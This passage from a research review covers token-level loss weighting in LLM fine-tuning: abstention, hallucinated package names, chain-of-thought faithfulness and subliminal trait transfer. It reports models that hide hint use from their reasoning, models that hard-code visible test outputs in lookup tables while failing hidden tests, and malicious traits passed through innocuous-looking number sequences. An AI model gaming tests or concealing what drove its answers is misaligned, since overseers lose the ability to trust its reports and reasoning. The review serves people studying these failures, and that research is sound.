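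With either mask, every model gave more right answers, but five of the eight also gave more wrong ones. The exceptions were the two Llama models and Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.2-3B, minimal masking raised right answers from 60.5% to 62.3% and cut wrong ones from 14.9% to 12.4%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Gemma-3-12B was the only exception, and minimal masking increased the larger Llama model's wrong answers from 23.8% to 30.2%.

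Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training without a mask reinforces false answers, but in their results the unmasked versions of most models made fewer false statements. Masking seems mainly to have changed how readily the models answered.

A further experiment shows that a model's abstention has to match what that model knows. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 30% of questions after training on its own self-checks, but on only 0.3% after training on those of Gemma-2-9B. After training on Gemma's self-checks, 69.2% of Qwen's answers were right, barely above the 67.6% before training. Self-checks from a smaller model in Qwen's own family worked much better.

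### Lowering confidence in doubtful facts

Masking a doubtful fact stops the model from learning it directly, but doesn't reduce any confidence the model already has. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep the ordinary loss on every response token and add a penalty for high confidence in poorly supported facts. They first divide each training response into simple factual claims and give each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1. A sentence that relies on an earlier, riskier one takes on the higher score. The loss is

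L = L_ordinary + λ × (1/N) Σ αₜ × (−ln(1 − pₜ))

where the sum covers the N tokens that state facts, pₜ is the probability the model gives to the training token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last factor is the unlikelihood loss that SLUNG used on toxic text.

The weight αₜ equals the token's risk if the token is the model's top prediction and would remain so after its probability is reduced. Otherwise, the weight is zero. The reduction multiplies the token's probability by one minus the risk and divides the remaining probability among the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities.

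Suppose the model gives the year "1932" a probability of 0.8 and the next most likely year 0.1. With a risk of 0.3, these probabilities would become 0.56 and 0.22. "1932" would still be the most likely year, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.8, they would become 0.16 and 0.42. The other year would then be more likely, so the penalty is zero. Xu and colleagues added this condition so that training wouldn't favour a different statement from the one in the data. As a result, the method penalises moderately doubtful facts but not the most doubtful ones. A fact with a risk of 1 never receives the penalty, and the ordinary loss continues to make it more probable.

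Where the penalty applies, it limits the model's confidence. If facts make up 30% of the tokens and a fact has a risk of 0.3, the ordinary loss and the penalty balance at a probability of about 0.91 when λ is 0.1, and 0.5 when λ is 1.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models on responses to real chat requests and averaged their scores on three factual tests. One test measures whether a model's output agrees with a reference text, and the other two measure how accurately the model answers questions when it can read retrieved passages. With λ at 0.1, the average rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B, and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Average general ability didn't fall for any of the models. The next table shows the effect of λ on Qwen3-4B.

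| Strength of the penalty, λ | Factual average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| 0.01 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| 0.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Xu and colleagues say that a stronger penalty improves factual accuracy but reduces general ability. There is some support for the loss of general ability, since the two strongest settings lowered the general average. However, the factual average hardly changed, and it was highest at a setting of 0.1. Much of the variation in general ability also comes from a single instruction-following test, on which scores ranged from 51.8 to 63.4.

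PRISM changes a model's confidence more directly than the other methods here, but none of its tests measures calibration. They show gains in accuracy and agreement with sources, so we can't tell whether the trained models are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

### A three-way mask for invented software packages

When a model writes code, it sometimes includes instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, which the next user then installs. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) trains models not to invent such names by sorting the tokens of the model's own answers into three groups.

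- Names of real packages get the ordinary loss, which reinforces them.
- Invented names get a loss that makes them less probable.
- All other tokens also get the ordinary loss, to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable.

The loss for an invented name is ln(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the model now gives the name divided by the probability the original model gave it. The setting β controls the strength. If β is 1, the loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.095 once the name is a tenth as likely as before, so training lowers the name's probability less forcefully as the name becomes less likely.

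At first, the researchers gave the third group no loss. The model's coding ability then deteriorated severely, and it often repeated itself without stopping. Training on other tokens changes parameters that the prediction of a zero-weight token also depends on, and the loss doesn't correct that prediction if it gets worse.

Labels are easy to obtain because a program can look up every name in the public registry of Python packages. The model answers a set of coding requests, trains on the labelled answers several times, and then answers again. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it.

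For a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the share of invented names fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score also fell, from 77.4 to 73.2. Suppression and reinforcement both helped the smaller model, which still invented about 12% of names when the researchers removed either one. For the larger model, suppression alone reduced the share to 7.1%, while reinforcement alone reduced it only to 24.1%.

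The test requests were 40 rewordings of the 20 training requests, so the results show that the effect survives a change of wording but provide little evidence about new tasks. The lookup also checks only whether a package exists, not whether it suits the task. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method reinforces that name.

This training replaces invented package names with real ones. For a request about web servers, for example, the probability of the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" fell towards zero, while that of the real packages "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" rose. The model therefore makes fewer false statements, but the researchers didn't test whether it would answer "I don't know" when it couldn't name a suitable package.

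### Weighting examples by what the model knows

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) addresses abstention directly. Before fine-tuning, the model answers each training question five times, and a judge model counts the correct answers. If the share of correct answers is K, the example's weight is

w = (5K + 1) / 6

A fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of one sixth. The weight multiplies the loss on the whole answer, so this method weights examples rather than individual tokens. For facts the model never gets right, the researchers also add an "I don't know" token after the answer, so the trained model gives its guess and then marks it as doubtful.

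The main experiments used Llama 3.2-3B and three question sets: HaluEval (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and SciQ (science). Accuracy, including marked answers, was 0.1 to 1.9 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares the method with R-Tuning, which adds the same token to unknown examples without weighting them. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy and precision figures.

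| Test | R-Tuning, right answers marked | R-Tuning, wrong answers marked | Weighted, right answers marked | Weighted, wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

Knowledge-weighted training made the model much less likely to mark correct answers as uncertain, but it also left far more wrong answers unmarked, including more than three quarters of those on SciQ. The paper emphasises that 91% of the MedQA answers the model marked were wrong, compared with 83% for R-Tuning. Since about 80% of all answers on that test were wrong, marking answers at random would have scored nearly as well as R-Tuning on this measure.

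The weights have a similar effect to the masks in VeriFY. When the researchers gave every example the same weight, the share of right answers marked with the "I don't know" token on HaluEval doubled to 22%. The token appears only in the examples with the lowest weight, so weighting gives the model less training to use it. The weighted model used the token less often, but on new questions the share of answers it marked also fell steadily as the original model's knowledge rose. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that expressed confidence matches knowledge, although the model can express only two levels of confidence.

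The paper also tests SEAL (selective abstention learning), a token-level method unrelated to the data-selection method of the same name. Where the model's top prediction differs from the training token, SEAL moves part of the target probability to a refusal token. On the three tests above, it matched or beat example weighting on a combined measure of accuracy and abstention. On two sets of unfamiliar questions, its accuracy was about four points lower.

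### Token-level reinforcement learning

The methods so far mostly weight the tokens of a fixed training answer. In *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model writes new answers from supplied documents during training, and an evaluator finds the tokens that the documents don't support. If an answer contains two such tokens and 40 tokens of supported facts, each unsupported token gets a credit of −1 and each supported one gets +0.05, so the credits sum to zero. All other tokens get no credit. Training then makes the supported tokens more likely and the unsupported ones less likely.

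This precision matters because errors are sparse. In answers to financial questions, unsupported tokens made up 2.8% of an answer on average. BALTO raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers to these questions with no unsupported claims from 34.6% to 92.5%. The share fell to 78.2% without the positive credit, and to 82.4% when the penalty covered the whole claim instead of only the wrong figure or name.

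Some of the gain comes from the trained model giving less information. Its answers scored only 57.9% for informativeness relative to the original model's. Li and colleagues multiply the two measures to get an overall score, which rose from 34.6 to 53.6. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, training lowered the overall score from 57.1 to 37.3. The tests check whether answers agree with documents, so a model can pass them without being able to gauge the limits of its own knowledge.

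### Honesty after excess-loss selection

Excess-loss selection favours facts that the reference model predicts well and the training model doesn't. Pretraining is meant to teach such facts. During fine-tuning, however, selection could concentrate training on the facts that, given what Gekhman and colleagues found, are most likely to encourage guessing. A reference model that assigns low probability to hedging might make this worse.

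Neither Lin and colleagues nor the fine-tuning studies that retested Rho-1's rule measured abstention or calibration. The closest evidence again comes from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The table compares scores after fine-tuning on all response tokens with scores after fine-tuning on only the 60% or 80% with the highest excess loss.

| Study | Base model | All tokens | Excess-loss selection |
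|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3 | 45.6 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 54.6 |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 43.9 |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 52.8 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.5 | 46.5 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.8 | 52.1 |

Selection helped the larger Llama model in both studies and made little difference to the smaller one or to Mistral. Both Qwen models scored lower with it. When trained on a random selection of the same size, they scored 51.9 and 53.9, slightly higher than when trained on all tokens, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the drop. The choice of tokens therefore seems to affect how often a model repeats misconceptions, but whether it raises or lowers that rate depends on the model. To find out whether the choice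 also affects honesty, researchers would need to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and compare the models when they answer the same share of questions.

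## Token weighting and faithful reasoning

A model can answer correctly and still misdescribe how it reached the answer. Suppose a third of 12 pencils are red, and the model has to work out how many aren't. It writes "A third of 12 is 4, and 12 − 4 is 8", then answers "8". A developer can apply the loss to this whole response, mask the reasoning and apply the loss only to the final "8", or remove the reasoning from the training text so that "8” directly follows the question. A mask can also cover single steps, as when VeriFY masks the false steps in its self-checks.

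All these options train the model to answer "8", but only a loss on the reasoning trains it to write the reasoning. Even that loss doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the model can learn to write plausible steps while getting the answer some other way.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can't read a model's actual reasoning process, so they change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

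- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer rarely changed, the model had probably settled on it early.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the extra computation alone improved the answers.

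The table gives results for four of the question sets. The second and third columns show the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened. The last two give accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
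| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning affected answers strongly in algebra but barely in easy science. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and using dots in its place brought no improvement. On seven of the eight datasets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning.

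Faithful reasoning can get a low score when a model already knows the answer to an easy question but still correctly describes why it is right. A high score is also possible when reasoning influences the answer but omits something else that influenced it. To look for omissions, researchers often add a misleading hint to the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much weight each test deserves without independent knowledge of the model's real process.

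### Training on answers without reasoning

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports versions of these tests run before and after fine-tuning. In three of the four datasets, the training responses contained no reasoning. After training on medical exam or common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct more often kept its answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short or replaced part of it with filler. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little.

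The Llama result may reflect worse reasoning rather than a hidden process. In one example, the fine-tuned model repeated almost the same sentence about eye pain and blurry vision at every step, and such text contains nothing that could change an answer. The fourth dataset, school mathematics, did include worked steps, and training on it harmed faithfulness less. But the subject and the form of the answers also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including reasoning.

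In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. The model can decide directly or write out its reasoning first. Speaking is right at about 13% of the moments in the dataset, so the main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on speaking and silence. Decision-only training put the loss on the token for speaking or silence, with no reasoning before it.

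| Model | How it decides | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent | Silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Directly | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original | After reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on decisions | Directly | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on decisions | After reasoning | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Training on decisions alone produced a model that classified well when it answered directly but did worse than the original when it reasoned first, mostly because it spoke more often. With reasoning, the original model spoke at 42% of the right moments and 23% of the wrong ones, a gap of 19 percentage points. After training, it spoke at 76% and 62%, a gap of 14 points. The published error rates imply that the test contained only 38 right moments, so the model's ability to tell right moments from wrong ones may not have changed.

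Decision-only training improved the reasoned decisions of Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, as well as its direct ones. Its score with reasoning rose from 0.494 to 0.562. Mendi and Bent treat the gap between 0.562 and the trained model's direct score of 0.713 as the same loss. But since the score with reasoning rose, the evidence that decision-only training generally damages reasoning is weak.

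The researchers also trained probes to predict the decision from the model's internal state, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the trained model decided directly, a probe applied before it produced any output scored 0.997. For the original model, a probe applied just before the reasoning scored 0.664, barely more than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text of the conversation. The score stayed near that level for the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 by the end. This suggests that the original model reaches its decision while reasoning, although a late probe may be detecting a decision the model has already written down. The researchers probed the trained model only in its direct mode, so the results don't show whether it decides in advance when it does reason.

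Mendi and Bent found a further weakness in the truncation test. Cutting the original model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Disrupting the format pushes this model back towards its direct mode, in which it speaks almost all the time, so many of the changed decisions depend little on the content of the reasoning. The difference of 12.6 points is a better estimate of how much the first half of the reasoning contributed.

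### Masking the model's own reasoning

If training on bare decisions teaches a model to skip its reasoning, keeping the reasoning in the text but masking the loss on it might prevent this. Mendi and Bent collected reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written itself and trained the model only on the decision that followed. The model still reasoned in about 99% of test cases, but its decisions did not improve.

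| Share of training examples where speaking was right | Macro-F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.536 |
| 13% | 0.455 |
| 38% | 0.372 |
| 50% | 0.357 |

Mendi and Bent attribute the drop to training mixtures in which speaking was right more often than in the test. The trend fits this explanation, and with the 50% mixture, the model still ranked the moments about as well as before. But the score also fell with the 13% mixture, which matched the real proportion, so the mixture can't explain the whole drop.

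The choice of examples probably explains why there was no gain. The researchers kept only reasoning that had led to the right decision, because reasoning written to justify a known answer would be unfaithful from the start. But after such reasoning, a model usually gives the right decision a probability close to 1, so it learns very little from these examples. The selection also leaves out the cases the model gets wrong, so it isn't trained on them.

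The comparison with decision-only training can't isolate the effect of the mask either, because the masked run used half the learning rate, half the batch size, twice as many passes through the data and different examples. A fair test would train on the same reasoning with the same settings, once with the mask and once without. The 99% figure shows only that the model still wrote reasoning, not whether that reasoning influenced its decisions. Mendi and Bent tested for that influence in the original model and in models trained with reinforcement learning, but not in the masked ones.

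### When only the answer earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward for the answer also trains the reasoning, even if nobody grades it. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight responses to a prompt are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training therefore makes all the reasoning in the right responses more likely, including any irrelevant or misleading steps. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that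 prompt. In Mendi and Bent's first runs, this happened in about 15 of every 16 groups of responses.

A penalty on the answer can spread to the reasoning in the same way. For example, a grader might read only the final answer and deduct a point if it mentions a hint in the question. Responses that mention the hint in the answer probably also mention it in the reasoning, so the lower advantage discourages both. A developer could remove this direct pressure on the reasoning by applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens, which gives the reasoning tokens a weight of zero for that part of the reward. The penalty could still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both parts of the response, and because leaving the hint out of the reasoning may make the model more likely to leave it out of the answer.

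Reasoning and answers often differ in what they disclose. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, in 11.8% in neither, and in 0.5% only in the answer. The share with hint words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

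Young suggests that rewards based only on answers may cause this difference, but the study compares finished models and doesn't vary how they were trained. The keyword lists also include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear by chance in reasoning thousands of tokens long. In another study, Young found that changing only the classifier could shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

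Training that rewards only outcomes may also make the reasoning hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, all trained this way, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models wrote more legible reasoning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

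Faithfulness is hard to reward directly because the reward needs a good measure of it. Mendi and Bent gave a 30% bonus for correct decisions that changed when they cut the reasoning short. They then measured the reasoning's contribution by comparing truncation with filler, as before. It was 6 to 11 points in three runs with the bonus, −7 to 11 points in three runs without it, and 12.6 points in the original model. The bonus didn't control for disrupted format, so a model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning rather than its content.

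### Blocking the shortcut from prompt to answer

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) change which parts of the model's computation a reward can train. They describe reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the answer's tokens can bypass the written reasoning by attending directly to the prompt and picking up a hint there.

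They tried four changes to GRPO. All of them leave the sampled responses and the rewards as they were.

**The attention mask** removes the shortcut while the software computes the update. If zᵢⱼ is the attention score from position i to position j, before the softmax, the mask sets

zᵢⱼ = −∞ for every i in the answer and j in the prompt

The answer's tokens then do not attend to the prompt. The drawback is that the model trains under different conditions from those in which it wrote the response.

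The gradient mask avoids this mismatch. It leaves every attention score unchanged but treats the scores between answer and prompt as constants, using the stop-gradient operation that also appears in dynamic fine-tuning. The model can still use the shortcut, but the update doesn't directly strengthen it.

**Reasoning-only gradients** let training adjust the model only through what it computes at reasoning positions. For a layer with inputs X, parameters W and b, and a mask m that is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, the output is

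Y = (m ⊙ X)W + ((1 − m) ⊙ X) sg(W) + b

where ⊙ multiplies each position by its mask value. The output is the same as usual, but W receives a gradient only from the reasoning positions. This is almost the reverse of masking the loss on the reasoning. The answer's loss still counts, but the model has to reduce it mainly by improving what it computes while it reasons.

**Adversarial training** shifts the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction that raises the loss, so that relying on the prompt alone is less useful.

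Even when answer tokens are blocked from attending to the prompt, the answer can still use a hint that the written reasoning never mentions. This is possible because the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens already contain information from the prompt. Methods that block this attention therefore need behavioural tests as well as a plausible design.

In the first test, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model learned arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its reasoning seldom contained them. All four methods substantially increased how often the reasoning contained the guess. Reasoning-only gradients also gave clearly higher accuracy when the guess was wrong. However, the measure counts any appearance of the guessed number, so a model that works towards that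 number as its answer would also score well.

In the second test, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended on passing visible tests, which a model can do without fixing anything by listing the expected outputs in a lookup table. Models trained with each method wrote many such tables. Nearly all of the smaller model's programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed the hidden ones. With ordinary training or the gradient mask, the reasoning almost never included the table. It appeared there much more often with the other three methods, most consistently with reasoning-only gradients.

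This helps someone who monitors the reasoning, but it isn't an admission. In one published example, the model describes a faulty loop in its reasoning, says it will write a corrected version and then lists the table. Anyone who read the program would also have found the table. The gradient mask failed on this task, which suggests that blocking the gradient along one route is not enough when the model can still use that route.

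The third test trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics without hints, using either ordinary training or reasoning-only gradients. The two attention-based methods required too much computation to include. The two trained models solved ordinary problems equally well and followed wrong hints about equally often. Among responses that followed a hint, those from the model with ordinary training mentioned it less often as training went on, while about 90% of those from the model trained with reasoning-only gradients mentioned it at least implicitly.

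Jia and colleagues also measured how strongly the answer's loss responds to small changes in each input token, and compared the totals for the prompt and the reasoning. These scores mostly agreed with the behavioural results. But they add up the effects of all the tokens, so longer reasoning tends to get a larger share even if each token matters little. The researchers checked the scores on only two models, one of which acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. An alternative score, based on how much the answer's probabilities changed without the reasoning, ranked those two models in the wrong order.

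### Training on forking tokens

Methods that select tokens within the reasoning usually aim to improve accuracy. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) selected tokens by entropy, the measure of uncertainty that ESLM also uses. They computed it for more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning about competition mathematics. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while the top 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The highest-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which connect steps or start a new line of argument. Word endings and parts of formulas were among the tokens with the lowest entropy.

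Wang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens "forking tokens". When they made the model's choices moderately more random at these positions, its answers improved. Extra randomness at the other positions made its answers worse and could produce nonsense.

They then used a variant of GRPO that masks the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics tests and average response length in tokens.

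| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The largest gain was on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 45.6% to 56.7%. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the gain is about three more correct answers. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy worked much worse than using all tokens.

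Later results were mixed. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base several times with each method. The average score over four tests was 34.4 with all tokens, 34.4 with high-entropy tokens and 33.7 with a random 20%. On AIME questions, the scores were 5.8 with all tokens, 1.8 with high-entropy tokens and 8.1 with the random selection. Wang and colleagues had also found almost no gain at this size, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. The random selection did nearly as well on average as the high-entropy tokens, which again shows why tests of selection need a random control.

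*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) reproduced the benefit on AIME problems, where training on high-entropy tokens beat training on all tokens or on random ones. On questions about images, however, the average score was 56.5 with the top 20% of tokens by entropy and 57.1 with all tokens. Many of the tokens that depended most on the image had low entropy, because the image made the model more certain. Selecting by entropy missed 41% of these image-dependent tokens. Researchers have since tried other ways to select tokens. *GMTS* (2026) keeps those with the largest gradients, and *Beyond Entropy* (2026) looks for tokens at branching points whose probability distributions stand out.

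None of these comparisons measured faithfulness. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, response length and entropy, and the two retests focus on accuracy. The longer responses don't show that the reasoning is faithful, since a model can write "however" more often without the extra steps affecting its answer. Entropy is also a poor guide to which parts of the reasoning matter. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that using entropy to choose which steps to keep was no better than choosing at random, and that the information needed for the answer was spread over the whole text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses high-entropy tokens only as candidates when looking for unfaithful reasoning, then tests how much each one affects the rest of the reasoning, because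 some are merely connecting words.

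## How a reference model's biases reach the trained model

Entropy-based selection uses only the model in training, while excess-loss selection also uses a reference model, whose probabilities reflect the text it learned from. If that text rarely expresses doubt, or comes mostly from one kind of writer, the reference model gives a low probability to expressions of doubt or to other writers' text, and selection leaves more of them out of the loss. None of the excess-loss studies described so far measured how much of this bias the trained model picks up. In other studies, which used similar scores to select whole examples, some models acquired traits that the selected text never mentioned.

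### From a log ratio to a bias

Selection by excess loss, ln(p_ref / p_train), favours tokens to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the training model does. This is why it dropped "perhaps" in the earlier four-token example. Applying it to a whole corpus should also change how often the trained model hedges.

Suppose that writers in the corpus use "perhaps" 20% of the time at a certain point in a sentence, and that all other continuations count as a single token, for simplicity. The training model has learned these proportions, but a reference model trained on confident worked solutions gives "perhaps" a probability of only 0.05. Suppose also that selection keeps only tokens with an excess loss above 0.02. The excess loss is ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39, for "perhaps" and ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, for the alternative, so selection drops "perhaps" and keeps the alternative.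 Training on the alternative alone lowers the probability of "perhaps" until it reaches about 0.07, when the alternative's excess loss has fallen to 0.02 and selection drops it too. The model now uses "perhaps" in about 7% of such sentences, compared with 20% in its training text.

This is only a prediction, because in real training the cut-off changes from batch to batch and the model uses the same parameters in many other contexts. The bias could also be reversed, since a reference model trained on cautious scientific reviews might favour hedges.

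Dropping "perhaps" from the loss is weaker than training against it. In ordinary training, each sentence with "perhaps" pushes the word's score up by 0.80, and each sentence without it pushes the score down by 0.20. When 20% of sentences contain the word, these pushes cancel. Dropping the word removes the upward push and leaves an average downward push of 0.16 per sentence. An unlikelihood loss would replace the upward push with a downward one, for an average of 0.20. The two methods have similar effects at first, but the unlikelihood loss keeps lowering the word's probability until it has almost disappeared, whereas token selection stops lowering it near the reference model's probability. The model also still reads "perhaps" as context when the word is dropped from the loss.

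Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe another way to interpret the log ratio. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, a reward r leads to a new model whose probabilities are proportional to

p_base × exp(βr)

where β sets the strength of the reward. Conversely, for almost any two models, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one into the other, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Excess loss is then the reward that would turn the training model into the reference model. That reward covers everything on which the two models differ, which may include tone and opinions as well as skill in mathematics.

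### Traits hidden in number sequences

Subliminal learning is the passing of a trait from one model to another through training data that doesn't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. For example, they instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers often came to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of such a student's answers.

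Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, score each number sequence r with a difference of log-probabilities:

gap(r) = [ ln p(r | trait prompt) − average of ln p(r | neutral prompt) ] / number of tokens in r

The score resembles excess loss, but it uses a model instructed to have the trait as the reference model and the same model under neutral instructions as the training model. When the trait is a preference for owls, the "neutral" prompts express love for four other animals. Liu and colleagues prove that for sequences written under the trait prompt, the gap between the two losses, before dividing by length, is at least zero on average, although single sequences can score below zero.

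They sorted sequences by gap into six groups of 10,000 and trained a separate student on each group. The teacher for the malicious trait was told to behave maliciously. The teacher for the owl trait was told to love cats, so any increase in preference for owls probably came from the sorting. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned owls and the percentage that a judge model rated as misaligned. Before training, both models mentioned owls in about 1% of answers and gave no misaligned answers.

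| Group, highest gap first | Qwen, owls | Qwen, misaligned | Llama, owls | Llama, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 36.4 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 41.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 32.7 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The Qwen model acquired both traits mainly from the groups with high gaps. For Llama, the ordering is weak, and the only clear effect is for owls in the top group. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results can vary widely between runs. In another of the team's experiments, three Qwen students trained with the same settings mentioned owls in 30.7% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

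Selecting the top-scoring sequences also added little when the whole pool already carried the trait. Training on a random 10,000 sequences from the malicious Qwen teacher produced 31.3% misaligned answers, compared with 36.4% for the top group. Selecting the lowest-scoring group had a larger effect, producing no misaligned answers.

In sequences of roughly 40 tokens, the five with the largest differences accounted on average for 71% of the total absolute gap for the malicious trait and 67% for owls. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. Training only on those tokens preserved the transfer, and masking them weakened it. So the loss weights on a small share of tokens can affect whether a student acquires a trait.

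The effect of any one sequence is hard to detect. A sequence's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far a single training step on it moved the student towards the trait. When the researchers trained ten students on ten groups of sequences for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. The correlation is stronger for groups because small effects in the same direction add up, while other influences partly cancel.

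Rho-1 recalculates its scores as the model learns, and Liu and colleagues also tested a version of this. They trained a Qwen student on 10,000 sequences and replaced 3,000 of them after each of the first nine passes. The student mentioned owls in 1.7% of answers when they chose the replacements at random, and in 96.1% when they chose those with the highest gaps according to the current student. For Gemma and Llama students trained on Qwen's sequences, the increase was only 0.4 to 3.8 points. Excess-loss selection should be less prone to such runaway growth, because a token's score falls as the model learns it.

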